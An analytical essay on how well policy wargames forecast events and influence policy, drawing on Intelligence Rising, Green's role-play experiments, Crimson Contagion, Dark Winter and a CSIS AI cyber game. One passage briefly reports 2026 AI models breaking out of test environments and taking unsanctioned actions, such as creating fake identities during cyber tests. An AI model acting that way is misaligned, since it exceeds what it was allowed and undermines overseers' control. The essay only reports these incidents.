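Games produce some small claims that later events can settle, such as which agency will run out of money in an emergency, though nobody can grade a player's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. Few organisers have gone back to check these smaller claims. Most, like RAND and the makers of SimHealth, never promised to predict anything. An organiser who claims only that a scenario is plausible can't be proved wrong if it doesn't happen and can take little credit if it does.

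A long list of findings is harder to check against later events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list 25 recurring trends in the AI game Intelligence Rising. If each had a 40% chance of coming true for reasons obvious to any newspaper reader, about ten would come true even if nobody had learned anything from the game, and a designer could honestly point to them as matches. In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game*, Gruetzemacher says that the AI race is very sensitive to changes of power in the United States and that "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". The last game in the study took place before the November 2024 election, so the finding came first. But nobody had written down beforehand what would count as a match, and Gruetzemacher was judging a game he had helped design.

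An exercise can also look mistaken because officials fixed a gap it exposed and so prevented the predicted failure.

### Acting out disputes that were already over

Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher from New Zealand, avoided most of these problems by using real disputes whose outcomes he knew and his participants did not. *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) opens with a story about the electricity company Contact Energy. The company wanted to know how its competitors would behave after the government broke up the state generator, so its executives played the managers of the generating companies. The behaviour in the role-play differed so much from what the executives believed that they ignored it. A manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future".

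To test whether this was luck, Green gave people a description of a dispute and a short list of possible decisions. Some picked the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email. Other participants, mostly students, each took a role and acted out the dispute until they reached a decision or ran out of time. Green counted each role-playing group's decision as a forecast.

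The 2002 study covered six disputes. Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, dropped one and added three, partly to give game theorists the kinds of conflict they prefer. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that were right.

| Dispute | Guessing at random | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
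| Dutch artists protest over government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players threaten to strike | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| A manufacturer offers to sell appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| One telephone company tries to buy another | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| British Steel's managers argue over new plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee contests her pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
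| Iraq and Syria near war over the Euphrates, 1975 | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Role-players were right twice as often as either of the other groups. The most common decision among the role-playing groups was correct for seven of the eight disputes, compared with three for the game theorists. Green and a colleague had asked 77 people, most of them academics, students and conflict practitioners, how accurate they expected each group to be. Their typical guess was higher for game theorists (50%) than for role-players (40%).

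The students' success is a partial answer to Levine's complaint that crisis games use "ersatz people". New Zealand students have little in common with the military rulers of Iraq and Syria, yet nine of their ten groups reached the same outcome as those rulers. Perhaps the position a person is in often matters more than who she is.

Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role thinking*, found that participants who thought about how each party would see a conflict, without acting it out, predicted its outcome only slightly better than chance. Second-year students were right 33% of the time and naval postgraduates, whom the researchers treated as experts, 31%, compared with 28% for random guessing. Groups that acted out the same nine conflicts were right 60% of the time. The improvement seems to come from people responding to one another, as Schelling argued when he defended crisis games at RAND.

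That matters for games in which nobody plays the opponent. In the dispute Green dropped, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about one of its products, and nobody represented the patients or the regulator. It was the only case in which game theorists did better than role-players, by 84% to 76%. Green left it out because the parties didn't interact, which is a fair reason, but this also removed the game theorists' best result. One case can't settle much, and the British Steel role-play shows that a committee can work when its members want different things. Still, the experiments support games with rival teams more strongly than they support RAND's Infinite Potential format, in which everybody advises the same president.

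Green acknowledges that eight conflicts are a small sample. For six of them, he or his colleagues wrote the lists of possible decisions after the dispute had ended, so the lists may leave out options that looked likely at the time. The game theorists may not have built any formal models, so the study compares role-play with their judgement more than with game theory.

Green's result is also limited as evidence about most policy games, because the players started from accurate descriptions of real disputes, each with a few parties and three to six possible decisions. A game about AI in 2035 starts from a situation that the designer invented. Good role-play might show what governments would do in that situation, but not whether it will arise.

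### Crimson Contagion and Covid-19

In August 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise involving 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carry a new strain of bird flu home from China, and the first American case appears in Chicago. Planners projected 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. HuffPost, summarising a New York Times report, remarks on the "eerie similarities" to the coronavirus pandemic. But the planners chose the virus, its origin and the projections before anybody played, so the exercise did not produce any of them.

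The findings are an unusually good test because HHS recorded them before the pandemic. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise Draft After-Action Report* (2019) dates from October. The final version's covering message is dated 9 December, three weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention learned of the outbreak, according to the majority report of the Senate Homeland Security Committee (2022). HuffPost reports that the government also did little about the findings before the pandemic, so reforms had not made them false.

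Several findings in HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) match what happened a few months later. The exercise found that HHS, which was supposed to lead the response, had no power to assign tasks to other departments and too little money to pay for their help. In March 2020 the White House put the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) in charge of coordination instead. The exercise also found that the country could not make or import enough masks, syringes and drugs, and that other countries would buy them first if it delayed. In the spring of 2020 hospitals ran short of masks and gowns. In both the exercise and the pandemic, states closed schools at different times.

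HHS was also wrong, or at least too pessimistic, about FEMA's disaster fund. It thought the fund would probably be unavailable, because the law behind it, the Stafford Act, does not list pandemics among major disasters and nobody had used it for a natural outbreak. In March 2020 the president declared a nationwide emergency under that law, and FEMA began to spend from the fund. The participants had identified a real legal doubt but did not anticipate how quickly a president could act despite it.

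The largest gap was that the exercise skipped the weeks in which officials have to work out whether an outbreak is serious. Play began 47 days after the first American case, when, in the scenario, HHS had already declared a public health emergency and the World Health Organization had declared a pandemic. The Senate committee's majority found that the initial federal response to Covid-19 did not reflect the severity of the crisis. The exercise could not have exposed that failure. An earlier review of a real epidemic had come closer to doing so. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, an article carried by Pulse Uganda, reports that an official named Kirchhoff found weaknesses in even measuring how fast Ebola was spreading.

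The scenario was also easier than the real pandemic because players had two tools that doctors lacked against Covid-19 in early 2020. A common class of antiviral drugs worked against the imaginary flu, and the government had stockpiled an older vaccine that could serve as a first dose.

It is also unclear how much playing the game contributed to the findings. HHS designed the exercise because the 2009 flu pandemic, Ebola and Zika had already shown that the country was badly prepared for emergencies that FEMA does not lead. The Senate committee's majority adds that officials and experts had warned of planning deficiencies for decades. An experienced official who did not take part in August 2019 might still have named the shortages of masks and money. She would have been less likely to predict that her colleagues would not know how to use the Defense Production Act, which speeds up the supply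 of critical goods, because people tend to discover such confusion when they try to use a law. *Biodefense* (2021), by the GAO, Congress's auditors, draws on both after-action findings and the Covid-19 response, but a comparison with people who had not taken part would have required somebody to question them before the pandemic.

### An exaggeration that came closer to the truth

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress faster in the game than they expected it to be in reality, so a critic in 2020 could fairly have called the pace exaggerated for effect. Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that by 2024, to their chagrin, the accelerated track had proved "surprisingly more accurate" than the pace they had expected. They note that AI experts and professional forecasters had also underestimated progress.

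Later events have not made the track look exaggerated. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that by May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own software. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that a mathematician at Anthropic later used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

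The designers' sincere estimate was less accurate than the one they chose for its effect on players, so a critic can't show that a rule is wrong by showing that its designers didn't believe it. A minister who played in 2021 and left thinking that AI might arrive sooner than she had expected would have revised her estimate in the right direction, even though the change came from a rule of the game.

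The game deserves less credit for this than it may seem to, because the pace was the designers' assumption rather than a finding from play. Designers who exaggerate for effect will sometimes be right, particularly when most people are underestimating, but the same habit could have led these designers to overstate the chance of war. They also made the comparison themselves, and did not publish a dated list of the technologies they had expected and when each arrived.

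### Four patterns from the AI game

Claims about what players did are a better test of the game itself. Four of them can be checked, at least partly, against the public record up to December 2026.

Players representing technology companies usually raced one another, telling governments that safety was vital while neglecting it themselves. Real companies also race. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes how the US Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Marks, an AI researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), says companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

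The claim about neglect is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reported in a separate article that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring, after their models broke out of test environments in the summer of 2026. The dispute with the Defense Department also fits poorly with another pattern on the designers' list, that American companies side with their government.

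Governments in the game mostly reacted to problems after they appeared. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same complaint about real governments in June 2026, writing that AI was moving at a "lightning pace" and policy "very slowly". His company wants particular rules, so he is not a neutral witness. The American government had begun to intervene in individual releases. According to an analysis in Lawfare that October, OpenAI at first limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), investors and executives objected to ad hoc decisions about access and said they wanted rules. The government was improvising, but it did not always wait for harm before acting, as governments in the game mostly did.

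Theft of research secrets or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) was among the most common events in the game. In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. The facilitators were still running games then, so they could have read about the charges. The case also involved one employee copying files, whereas states in the game often broke into a rival's systems and took what they needed to catch up. A successful theft may stay secret for years, so the game's pattern of frequent theft is difficult to disprove.

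The starkest finding was that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities. The delay was short. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) covered it on 10 August, and by 1 September the company was promising a broad release soon, with the strongest cyber abilities limited at first to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Still, a company under heavy commercial pressure did wait, which no team did in the game's final stage.

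Anthropic's conduct is more ambiguous. In August it said it had no plans to release a stronger system called Model 2. It described this as ordinary research practice, not a safety measure, and its staff were using the model heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). This makes Model 2 a doubtful example of a safety delay.

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far stronger than their public ones. Mills's report for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), drew on more than two dozen sources. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones, according to Daily Sabah's summary of the report. Anthropic replied that it might hold back releases even when this was costly, and OpenAI said that new safety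 requirements could slow its releases. Business Today's *Stop training new models* adds that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security.

This counts against the view that competition always prevents companies from waiting. It does not refute the facilitators' finding as worded, because nothing released or withheld so far has changed society as much as the steam engine did. It also shows a gap in the game's rules, which treat deployment as a single act, while a real company can use a model internally, give it to a few testers or sell it to everyone. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

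The score therefore depends on how broadly one words each pattern.

| Pattern | Broad wording | Score | Narrow wording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | AI companies compete hard | Hit | Companies neglect safety as the race tightens | Mixed |
| Governments react | Most AI policy comes after the problem | Probable hit | Governments don't step in before a model's full release | Miss |
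| Secrets are stolen | Somebody tries to steal AI secrets | Hit | States take leading companies' models | Unknown |
| Nobody delays | No company slows a release over safety | Miss | No company delays radically transformative AI over safety | Untested |

Three of the game's four patterns match later events if they are worded broadly, but most people who followed technology news in 2020 could have predicted those three without playing. If the patterns are worded narrowly, none clearly matches. This gives officials little reason to treat them as forecasts, though it doesn't make the game a bad one.

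A fair count should also include important events missing from the list. In 2026 AI models under test repeatedly took harmful actions that nobody had asked for. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber tests, including attempts to create fake online identities. The facilitators' twelve groups of patterns cover spying by states and companies but not break-ins by the AI systems themselves. The rules make a system's safety decisive mainly in the check at the top of the technology tree, which gave players little reason to expect such trouble earlier.

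Some apparent misses are only weak evidence against the games. Players representing China invaded Taiwan in about a third of the more recent games, and China had not invaded by December 2026. But most of those games had no invasion either, and a game can cover eight years or more. An event that happens in a third of games should be scored as a forecast with a probability of about one third, and a few years without an invasion hardly contradict that forecast.

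### Writing the predictions down first

Organisers could replace this kind of argument with a score by writing perhaps twenty yes-or-no questions before a session, each with a deadline and a named source that will settle it. One could be "Will OpenAI, Anthropic or Google announce before 2029 that it has delayed a model by at least 60 days for safety reasons?" A question like "Will AI companies neglect safety?" is too vague to score.

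They would then randomly divide the people who accepted the invitation into two groups. One group would play the game, while the other would get the same briefing and spend the same amount of time reading and discussing it. Everyone would give a probability for each question before and after the session, and somebody outside the team would keep the answers and later settle the questions.

The Brier score is a common way to score such forecasts. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows an invented example with four questions.

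| Question | Result | Everyone, before | Players, after | Readers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company delays a model by 60 days for safety | Yes | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Congress requires tests before release | No | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Prosecutors charge somebody with stealing model weights | Yes | 50% | 80% | 60% |
| The US and China agree to inspections | No | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Brier score | | 0.175 | 0.145 | 0.135 |

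The readers scored better than the players overall, because the players had become too sure that no company would ever wait. The players came closer on three of the four questions, so an organiser who counted only hits would call the game a success. Both groups improved on their earlier answers, which suggests that the briefing helped and that playing added nothing to it.

Four questions are far too few for a test, and even twenty may not be independent, since one election could settle several of them. RAND has run hundreds of simulations, so it could pool answers from many sessions. Organisers with enough games could also use the game outcomes as forecasts. If a treaty collapses in 12 of 40 games, the forecast would be 30%, which they could compare with the readers' answers. The players' opinions may well differ from what happens in their games, and it would be useful to know which is more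 accurate.

A game's predictions are harder to score when they concern a crisis that may never come. Organisers can ask about earlier steps, such as whether a government will name a lead agency by a certain date. They can also make a question conditional, for example on the government not changing the law in the meantime, so that a warning officials heeded doesn't count as a miss.

The quickest option is to follow Green and disguise a real dispute. A designer could turn the dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic into one between a ministry and a satellite company, and recruit players who don't recognise it. Somebody who doesn't know how the dispute ended should write the list of possible outcomes. This would avoid the main weakness in Green's lists.

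## Whether games change policy

A game can change a law even if its players predict events badly, and officials can ignore a game that exposed real weaknesses, as they did with much of Crimson Contagion before Covid-19. A policy decision that came after a game isn't enough to show that the game influenced it.

Suppose Norland's health minister plays the invented virus game in March and orders 60 million masks in May. The timing suggests that the game may have influenced her, but ministers order masks for many reasons. If she tells a reporter that the game convinced her, the evidence is stronger, although people often misjudge what changed their minds, and a game is a more interesting explanation to give than a budget meeting. An internal memo citing the game as the reason would be stronger still. The most useful document would be the ministry's draft budget from February. If it already included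 60 million masks, the game did not change the size of the order. But if it included only 20 million, and officials wrote in the memo that the players ran out of masks within a month, the game very probably led to the increase.

Organisers can rarely produce such a draft. For Dark Winter, the 2001 smallpox exercise, there is at least a vaccine contract from before the game to compare with what the government did afterwards.

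### Dark Winter

Four organisations ran the Dark Winter game at Andrews Air Force Base, near Washington, on 22 and 23 June 2001: a biodefence centre at Johns Hopkins University, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), the research institute ANSER, and the Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in Oklahoma City. Twelve current and former senior officials played members of the National Security Council. Sam Nunn, a former senator, played the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. According to the final script, *Dark Winter* by ANSER and the Memorial Institute, players received briefings, memos, newspaper summaries and video news clips, and some of the briefings set out policy options.

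*In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (CIDRAP News, 2002) describes a game in which terrorists released smallpox in shopping malls in Oklahoma City, Philadelphia and Atlanta, infecting 3,000 people. The government had 12 million doses of vaccine for the whole country. When the players first heard of the attack, there were 20 confirmed cases. They chose to vaccinate patients' contacts and essential workers in the affected states, and set some vaccine aside for the military. Six days later there were 2,000 cases in 15 states and most of the vaccine was gone. After 13 days there were 16,000 cases and 1,000 deaths, and no new vaccine would arrive for at least four weeks. Advisers told the players that, without vaccine or broad containment, the epidemic could reach 3 million cases and 1 million deaths.

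The organisers drew seven lessons, some about supplies, such as the lack of vaccine and hospital beds, and others about authority and knowledge. Keating said he had known nothing about a threat that could cause havoc in his state, and he told the federal players that governors would not let them turn states into "leper colonies". A dispute between a governor and Washington over who controls vaccine is a useful finding, like the missing emergency threshold in RAND Europe's exercises, and its usefulness does not depend on how fast smallpox spreads.

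### Ten infections per patient

The designers assumed that each patient would infect ten others. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control researcher at the University of Maryland, objected that this was about three times the historical average (Carnegie Endowment, 2006). J. Michael Lane, a former director of the American government's smallpox eradication programme, said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that patients rarely infected more than two or three people, partly because they were usually bedridden by the time they became infectious.

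Tara O'Toole, one of the main designers, answered the critics in 2009, when President Obama nominated her to run research at the Department of Homeland Security. In her testimony (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Nominations of Hon. Tara J. O'Toole and Jeffrey D. Zients*, 2011), she said the designers had looked at occasions when travellers brought smallpox into Europe. They excluded those in which nobody else caught it, and kept only winter outbreaks because a clever enemy would attack when the virus survives best. The rate in the six remaining outbreaks was between 9.3 and 17.3, so she considered ten conservative.

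Choosing winter is reasonable for a deliberate attack. Leaving out the cases in which the disease didn't spread is harder to defend, because it raises the average. O'Toole's reason was that European doctors of the time recognised smallpox quickly and isolated patients, which American doctors in 2001 might not have done. That supports a higher rate than the historical average, but it doesn't show how much higher. *Dark Winter*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's page about the exercise, simply describes the modelling inputs as fictional.

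Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001), in *Modeling Potential Responses to Smallpox as a Bioterrorist Weapon*, reviewed outbreaks from the 1960s and early 1970s and found that patients in most of them infected fewer than two people on average. These averages are probably too low, since they cover whole outbreaks that health workers eventually stopped. The researchers accepted that the rate might be higher among unvaccinated Americans, and used rates of 2, 3 and 5 in their model. British researchers writing in *Nature* came closer to O'Toole's figure. They expected 10 to 12 infections per patient before the authorities recognised the disease, and 4 to 6 for infections caught in the community, according to CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001).

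The exception in Meltzer's review was Yugoslavia in 1972, with an average of 8 to 11 new infections per case. Barrett, in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972*, argues that the game's epidemiological premises came largely from this outbreak. Eleven patients infected 140 people, or about 13 each, but those 140 infected only 23 more. Tenfold spread had therefore happened in a modern European country, but only for one round, while the worst case in Dark Winter requires three. The table shows the new infections in each round if nothing slows the disease.

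| Round | Each patient infects ten | Each patient infects three |
|---|---|---|
| Infected in the malls | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Next round | 30,000 | 9,000 |
| Round after that | 300,000 | 27,000 |
| Final round | 3,000,000 | 81,000 |

O'Toole told the senators that the rate "does not change the scenario in any way". She was right about the first half of the game. The 2,000 cases that players faced on the sixth day were fewer than the 3,000 people infected in the malls, so the shortage and the quarrels over vaccine had begun before the rate could matter. But changing the rate cuts the final round's worst case, the number reporters and politicians were most likely to remember, from 3 million infections to 81,000.

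Her team used a lower transmission rate in Atlantic Storm, a follow-up exercise in 2005. According to notes from the Center for Health Security (2022), each patient infected three people at first, and in the next round there was one infection for every four patients.

### What changed after the game

Critics of Dark Winter and its organisers have both credited it with a great deal of influence. The dates allow a partial check.

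| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) orders 40 million doses of new smallpox vaccine, due by 2004 |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter takes place; the government's vaccine advisers say the risk of an attack is too low to justify vaccinating people in advance |
| July 2001 | Nunn describes the exercise to Congress |
| September 2001 | Terrorists attack New York and Washington; Vice President Dick Cheney receives a briefing on Dark Winter; the CDC raises the order to 54 million doses and brings delivery forward to late 2002 |
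| October 2001 | The anthrax letters become public |
| March 2002 | The government has 209 million doses under contract |
| June 2002 | The advisers recommend vaccinating up to 20,000 health and emergency workers |
| December 2002 | President Bush announces a much larger vaccination programme |

The case that the game influenced policy rests mainly on the briefing. Randall Larsen, another of the designers, recalls in Recoil Offgrid's *Operation Dark Winter* that the White House asked for a briefing about nine days after the attacks. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school where O'Toole later worked, reports that Cheney had watched the videotapes and that the government ordered new vaccine "within the week". The change in the contract fits that account, and the anthrax letters can't explain the change because they only became public later.

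But the government had ordered the vaccine nine months before the game. Only the quantity and delivery date changed in September, and a health department spokesman gave the Los Angeles Times a different reason for the faster delivery, saying that Health Secretary Tommy Thompson had instigated meetings with regulators to speed it up. Thompson may have been acting on what the White House had learned from the briefing, or the attacks alone may have prompted him.

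The eleven weeks between the game and the attacks are also evidence against a large effect. The players were well connected and shaken by the experience, and Nunn took the message to Congress, but the vaccine's due date remained 2004. According to Pitt Med, relatively few people had heard of the exercise, and most of those who had were not terribly alarmed. Dark Winter had not alarmed the government by itself, so at most it gave officials who were already frightened a particular danger to worry about.

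When the Washington Post asked Lewis Libby, Cheney's chief of staff, about the briefing, he replied, "It's a dramatic briefing, but we were well on this road already." Scahill's *Germ Boys and Yes Men* quotes the remark and gives reasons to believe it. Cheney had taken a close interest in biological weapons since he was defence secretary during the Gulf War, and in 1996 Libby had published a novel about a smallpox epidemic. Libby had a motive to present the policy as Cheney's own judgement, just as O'Toole had a motive to credit the game. Still, the contract supports his claim on the vaccine supply.

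### Vaccinating people before an attack

The link to the vaccination programme of December 2002 is weaker. The main problem players faced in the game was a shortage of vaccine, which is a reason to buy more. It doesn't follow that anyone should be vaccinated before an attack, since the vaccine can cause serious illness and occasionally death.

People close to Dark Winter disagreed about widespread smallpox vaccination. Jerry Hauer, who took part in the exercise and later ran emergency preparedness at the health department, told Scahill that vaccinating the whole country was riskier than the threat justified. D. A. Henderson, who had led the worldwide eradication of smallpox and founded the Johns Hopkins centre, also opposed widespread vaccination. Cheney reportedly favoured it. All three men knew the same scenario, so their disagreement must have come from other things, such as how likely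 they thought an attack was, which they couldn't learn from the game.

The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) gives the fullest account of how the policy developed. The government's advisers had proposed a small programme. Meanwhile, officials suspected that Iraq had smallpox, and war was approaching. The institute found little information about how top officials made the decision, so the public record doesn't show how much the Dark Winter exercise influenced it.

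People cited the game in the public debate. Scientific American reports that Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld referred to it several times. A commentary from Harvard's Belfer Center cited it in warning that Saddam Hussein might send agents to spray smallpox in American shopping centres. These references show that people who were already worried found the game a useful illustration. The references may have spread that worry, but they don't show that the game changed anyone's decision.

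The programme soon stalled. According to The Nation's *A Pox on America*, the government planned to vaccinate half a million emergency room workers by late February 2003, followed by 10 million other emergency workers. By 28 March health workers had given 29,584 doses. Even if Dark Winter helped to persuade the White House, the hospitals that had to carry out the policy resisted it from the start, and at least ten health departments suspended vaccination after three vaccinated people died of heart attacks.

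### Biodefence spending and the organisers' defence

There is no documented case of a budget line that exists because of Dark Winter. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), Leitenberg complains that Congress appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years with virtually no analysis of the threat. If he is right, a vivid exercise could have swayed Congress in the absence of analysis, but so could the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, and Leitenberg doesn't trace any particular sum to the game. Scahill credits Cheney's lobbying of Congress for Project BioShield, a $6 billion plan to buy vaccines and drugs.

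Critics hold O'Toole partly responsible for the spending anyway. *New Homeland Security Science Chief Nominee Sparks Debate on Bioterror Threat* (Clark, 2009) quotes the microbiologist Richard Ebright, who pointed out that more than 400 institutions and 15,000 people had gained permission to handle deadly agents since 2001. He thought this had made another attack more likely. A game can therefore be faulted, as well as credited, for its influence on policy.

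Larsen replied that the exercises were meant to force the authorities to develop a strategy, and that biodefence money also improves public health services. He added that Leitenberg lacked the security clearance to judge the threat. That argument is hard to accept for an exercise whose organisers published their assumptions and wanted the public to take them seriously. Leitenberg also said that some of his information came from American intelligence sources.

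O'Toole was more direct, telling the Senate committee, "I make no apologies for my advocacy of the need for a stronger biodefense." Pitt Med says the organisers meant to shock influential people in Washington, and quotes her as saying the game "succeeded magnificently". She has a good case that officials who knew nothing about epidemics needed to learn quickly and that a polite report would not have taught them. Her openness also helps readers interpret the rate of ten, because designers who want to shock people have a reason to prefer the high end of a range, even if every number in it is defensible.

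### Clade X and Event 201

The Johns Hopkins centre ran two later pandemic exercises whose recommendations are easier to compare with what governments did. In Clade X, in Washington in May 2018, former officials and a serving member of Congress advised a fictional president about an engineered virus that killed about 150 million people. The organisers published six recommendations, including developing the ability to make vaccines against a new disease within months. In Event 201, which the centre ran with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation in New York in October 2019, business leaders and health officials responded to a fictional new coronavirus that killed 65 million people. The organisers issued seven recommendations soon afterwards, mostly about cooperation between governments and companies.

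A clear list of recommendations makes a game's influence easier to check, because readers can see what the organisers asked for and when. It also shows how much the organisers had decided in advance, since recommendations published with an exercise can hardly have depended much on what the players did that day.

The production of Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, a goal recommended in Clade X, is weak evidence that the exercise had influence. CEPI, an international coalition, had started work on faster vaccines in January 2017, more than a year before the exercise. The influence of Event 201 is even harder to assess because, within three months of it, governments were dealing with a real coronavirus, which gave them a far stronger reason to cooperate with vaccine makers than any game could. Neither exercise has a documented effect on a law or budget comparable to the effects claimed for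 Dark Winter.

### Games about water

An effect may be easier to find in local decisions about rivers and wells, because the players can often carry out what they agree. Brauner, Brumme and colleagues, in *More than Chair Circles?*, reviewed 27 studies of serious games about water governance. They say designers often want players to become more willing to accept certain measures. Games with that aim are advocacy, but the review doesn't count how many there are.

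The studies offer some evidence that players interact more as a game goes on and feel more urgency about the problem. Brauner and colleagues list influence on actual decisions among the effects that researchers expect but have not yet measured. In most of the games the players were students, many studies covered a single use of a game, and few followed players for long afterwards. The studies often couldn't separate the effect of the game from the effect of meeting the other players.

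One study in the review brought together about 20 people from both sides of the border between Texas and Mexico, where users pump more water from a shared aquifer than flows back into it. By the end of six online sessions, none of the participants accepted carrying on as before, but they did not agree on what to do instead. In another study, about a watershed in the United States, 60 officials, farmers and others competed to reduce damage from floods and drought. Of those surveyed, 64% said the scenarios were useful for future decisions. A follow-up survey could have recorded which decisions the participants went on to make.

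### Exercises about AI for officials and legislators

CSIS, one of the organisations behind Dark Winter, ran an exercise about AI and cyberattacks in Washington on 21 July 2026. Members and staff of the two House committees on homeland security and competition with China played the American side. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) shows Shri Thanedar, a Democratic congressman from Michigan, among them. Red Kraken, an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations, played China.

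CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a game set in 2027, when China has effectively quarantined Taiwan and wants to slow the movement of American forces. Each side distributes tokens over ten targets, such as ports, railways and the AI software that schedules cargo. A side wins a target if it has three more tokens there than its opponent. The American players spread their tokens widely. Their opponent, Red Kraken, then concentrated its attacks on West Coast ports, and in later turns attacked logistics software that the Americans had left undefended.

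CSIS concludes that an adaptive attacker will find neglected systems. That is probably true of real attackers, but the game's rules nearly guaranteed it. If each side has 20 tokens and the defenders put two on each of the ten targets, an attacker who has seen this needs five tokens to win at a target, so it can win at four. The defenders could protect the ports better only by leaving something else more exposed. Members of Congress may have learned something about how hard defence is, but the game can't show which real systems are weakest, or that Red Kraken behaves as Beijing would.

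CSIS wanted to find out how to improve American cyber defences, and it published a list of requests to Congress:

- more money and oversight to encourage agencies to use games with AI opponents;
- a lasting renewal of the law on sharing information about cyber threats;
- support for a bill that would restore a centre through which states share such information;
- an extension of cybersecurity grants for state and local governments to 2035.

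The first request would benefit organisations that build such games, including CSIS. The organisers therefore have something to gain from the lesson, which is a different problem from a sponsor interfering with a game. The third request concerns a bill introduced in June, a month before the exercise, so the exercise can't have inspired the bill, though it could have won it some votes. No documented law, budget or official plan cites the exercise.

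The AI Futures Project, a non-profit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, used games mainly to improve its own forecasts. It ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. More than 100 people, many of them specialists in AI or its governance, commented on the scenario. Its authors said they were aiming for accuracy and presented neither of its two endings as a recommendation.

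Vice President JD Vance said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but he was referring to the written scenario, not the project's exercises. Two months later the administration published an action plan to speed up American AI development, which a reader alarmed by the scenario would be unlikely to support. No law, budget or official plan is known to be based on the exercises. The same is true of RAND's AI games, though many serving officials have played them.

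### Games from people who want faster AI

Policy games by organisers who want faster AI development or lighter regulation are harder to find, and those that exist are mostly about using AI in war. In *Agentic Warfare*, Scale AI, which sells AI to the American military, recommends that every major military wargame using AI compare staffs with and without AI agents, and that the deputy secretary order this immediately. The comparison is a good idea, and better than anything most designers of AI governance games have tried. But the paper also calls for connecting the results to "force-wide adoption", which treats adoption as the goal before the trials have taken place. A fair trial would have to allow for the staffs without agents doing better.

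The paper praises the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy for already putting speed first, so the paper can't be the source of that policy, though it might help extend it. No documented order cites the paper's recommendations.

The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, hosted a different kind of game with the university's National Security Institute. The institute's *AI vs. Human Decision-Making* describes a crisis over Taiwan in which people played one American security cabinet and AI systems played another. Participants and the audience then compared the results. The organisers wanted to explore how AI might affect decisions in a crisis, and the game did not address how strictly governments should regulate AI. It has no documented effect on policy either.

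An advocate of lighter regulation could easily design a game with a stronger message. Players might run a hospital that has to wait three years for permission to use a diagnostic AI system while patients die. This game would be open to the same objections as Dark Winter.

CSIS has suggested that congressional committees test provisions of a bill against an AI opponent while they are still drafting it, which would make such questions easier to answer. If a committee kept the draft from before the game and recorded what its members changed afterwards and why, outsiders could see what the game had altered. Whether the new text was better would depend on whether the AI opponent had behaved like a real one.
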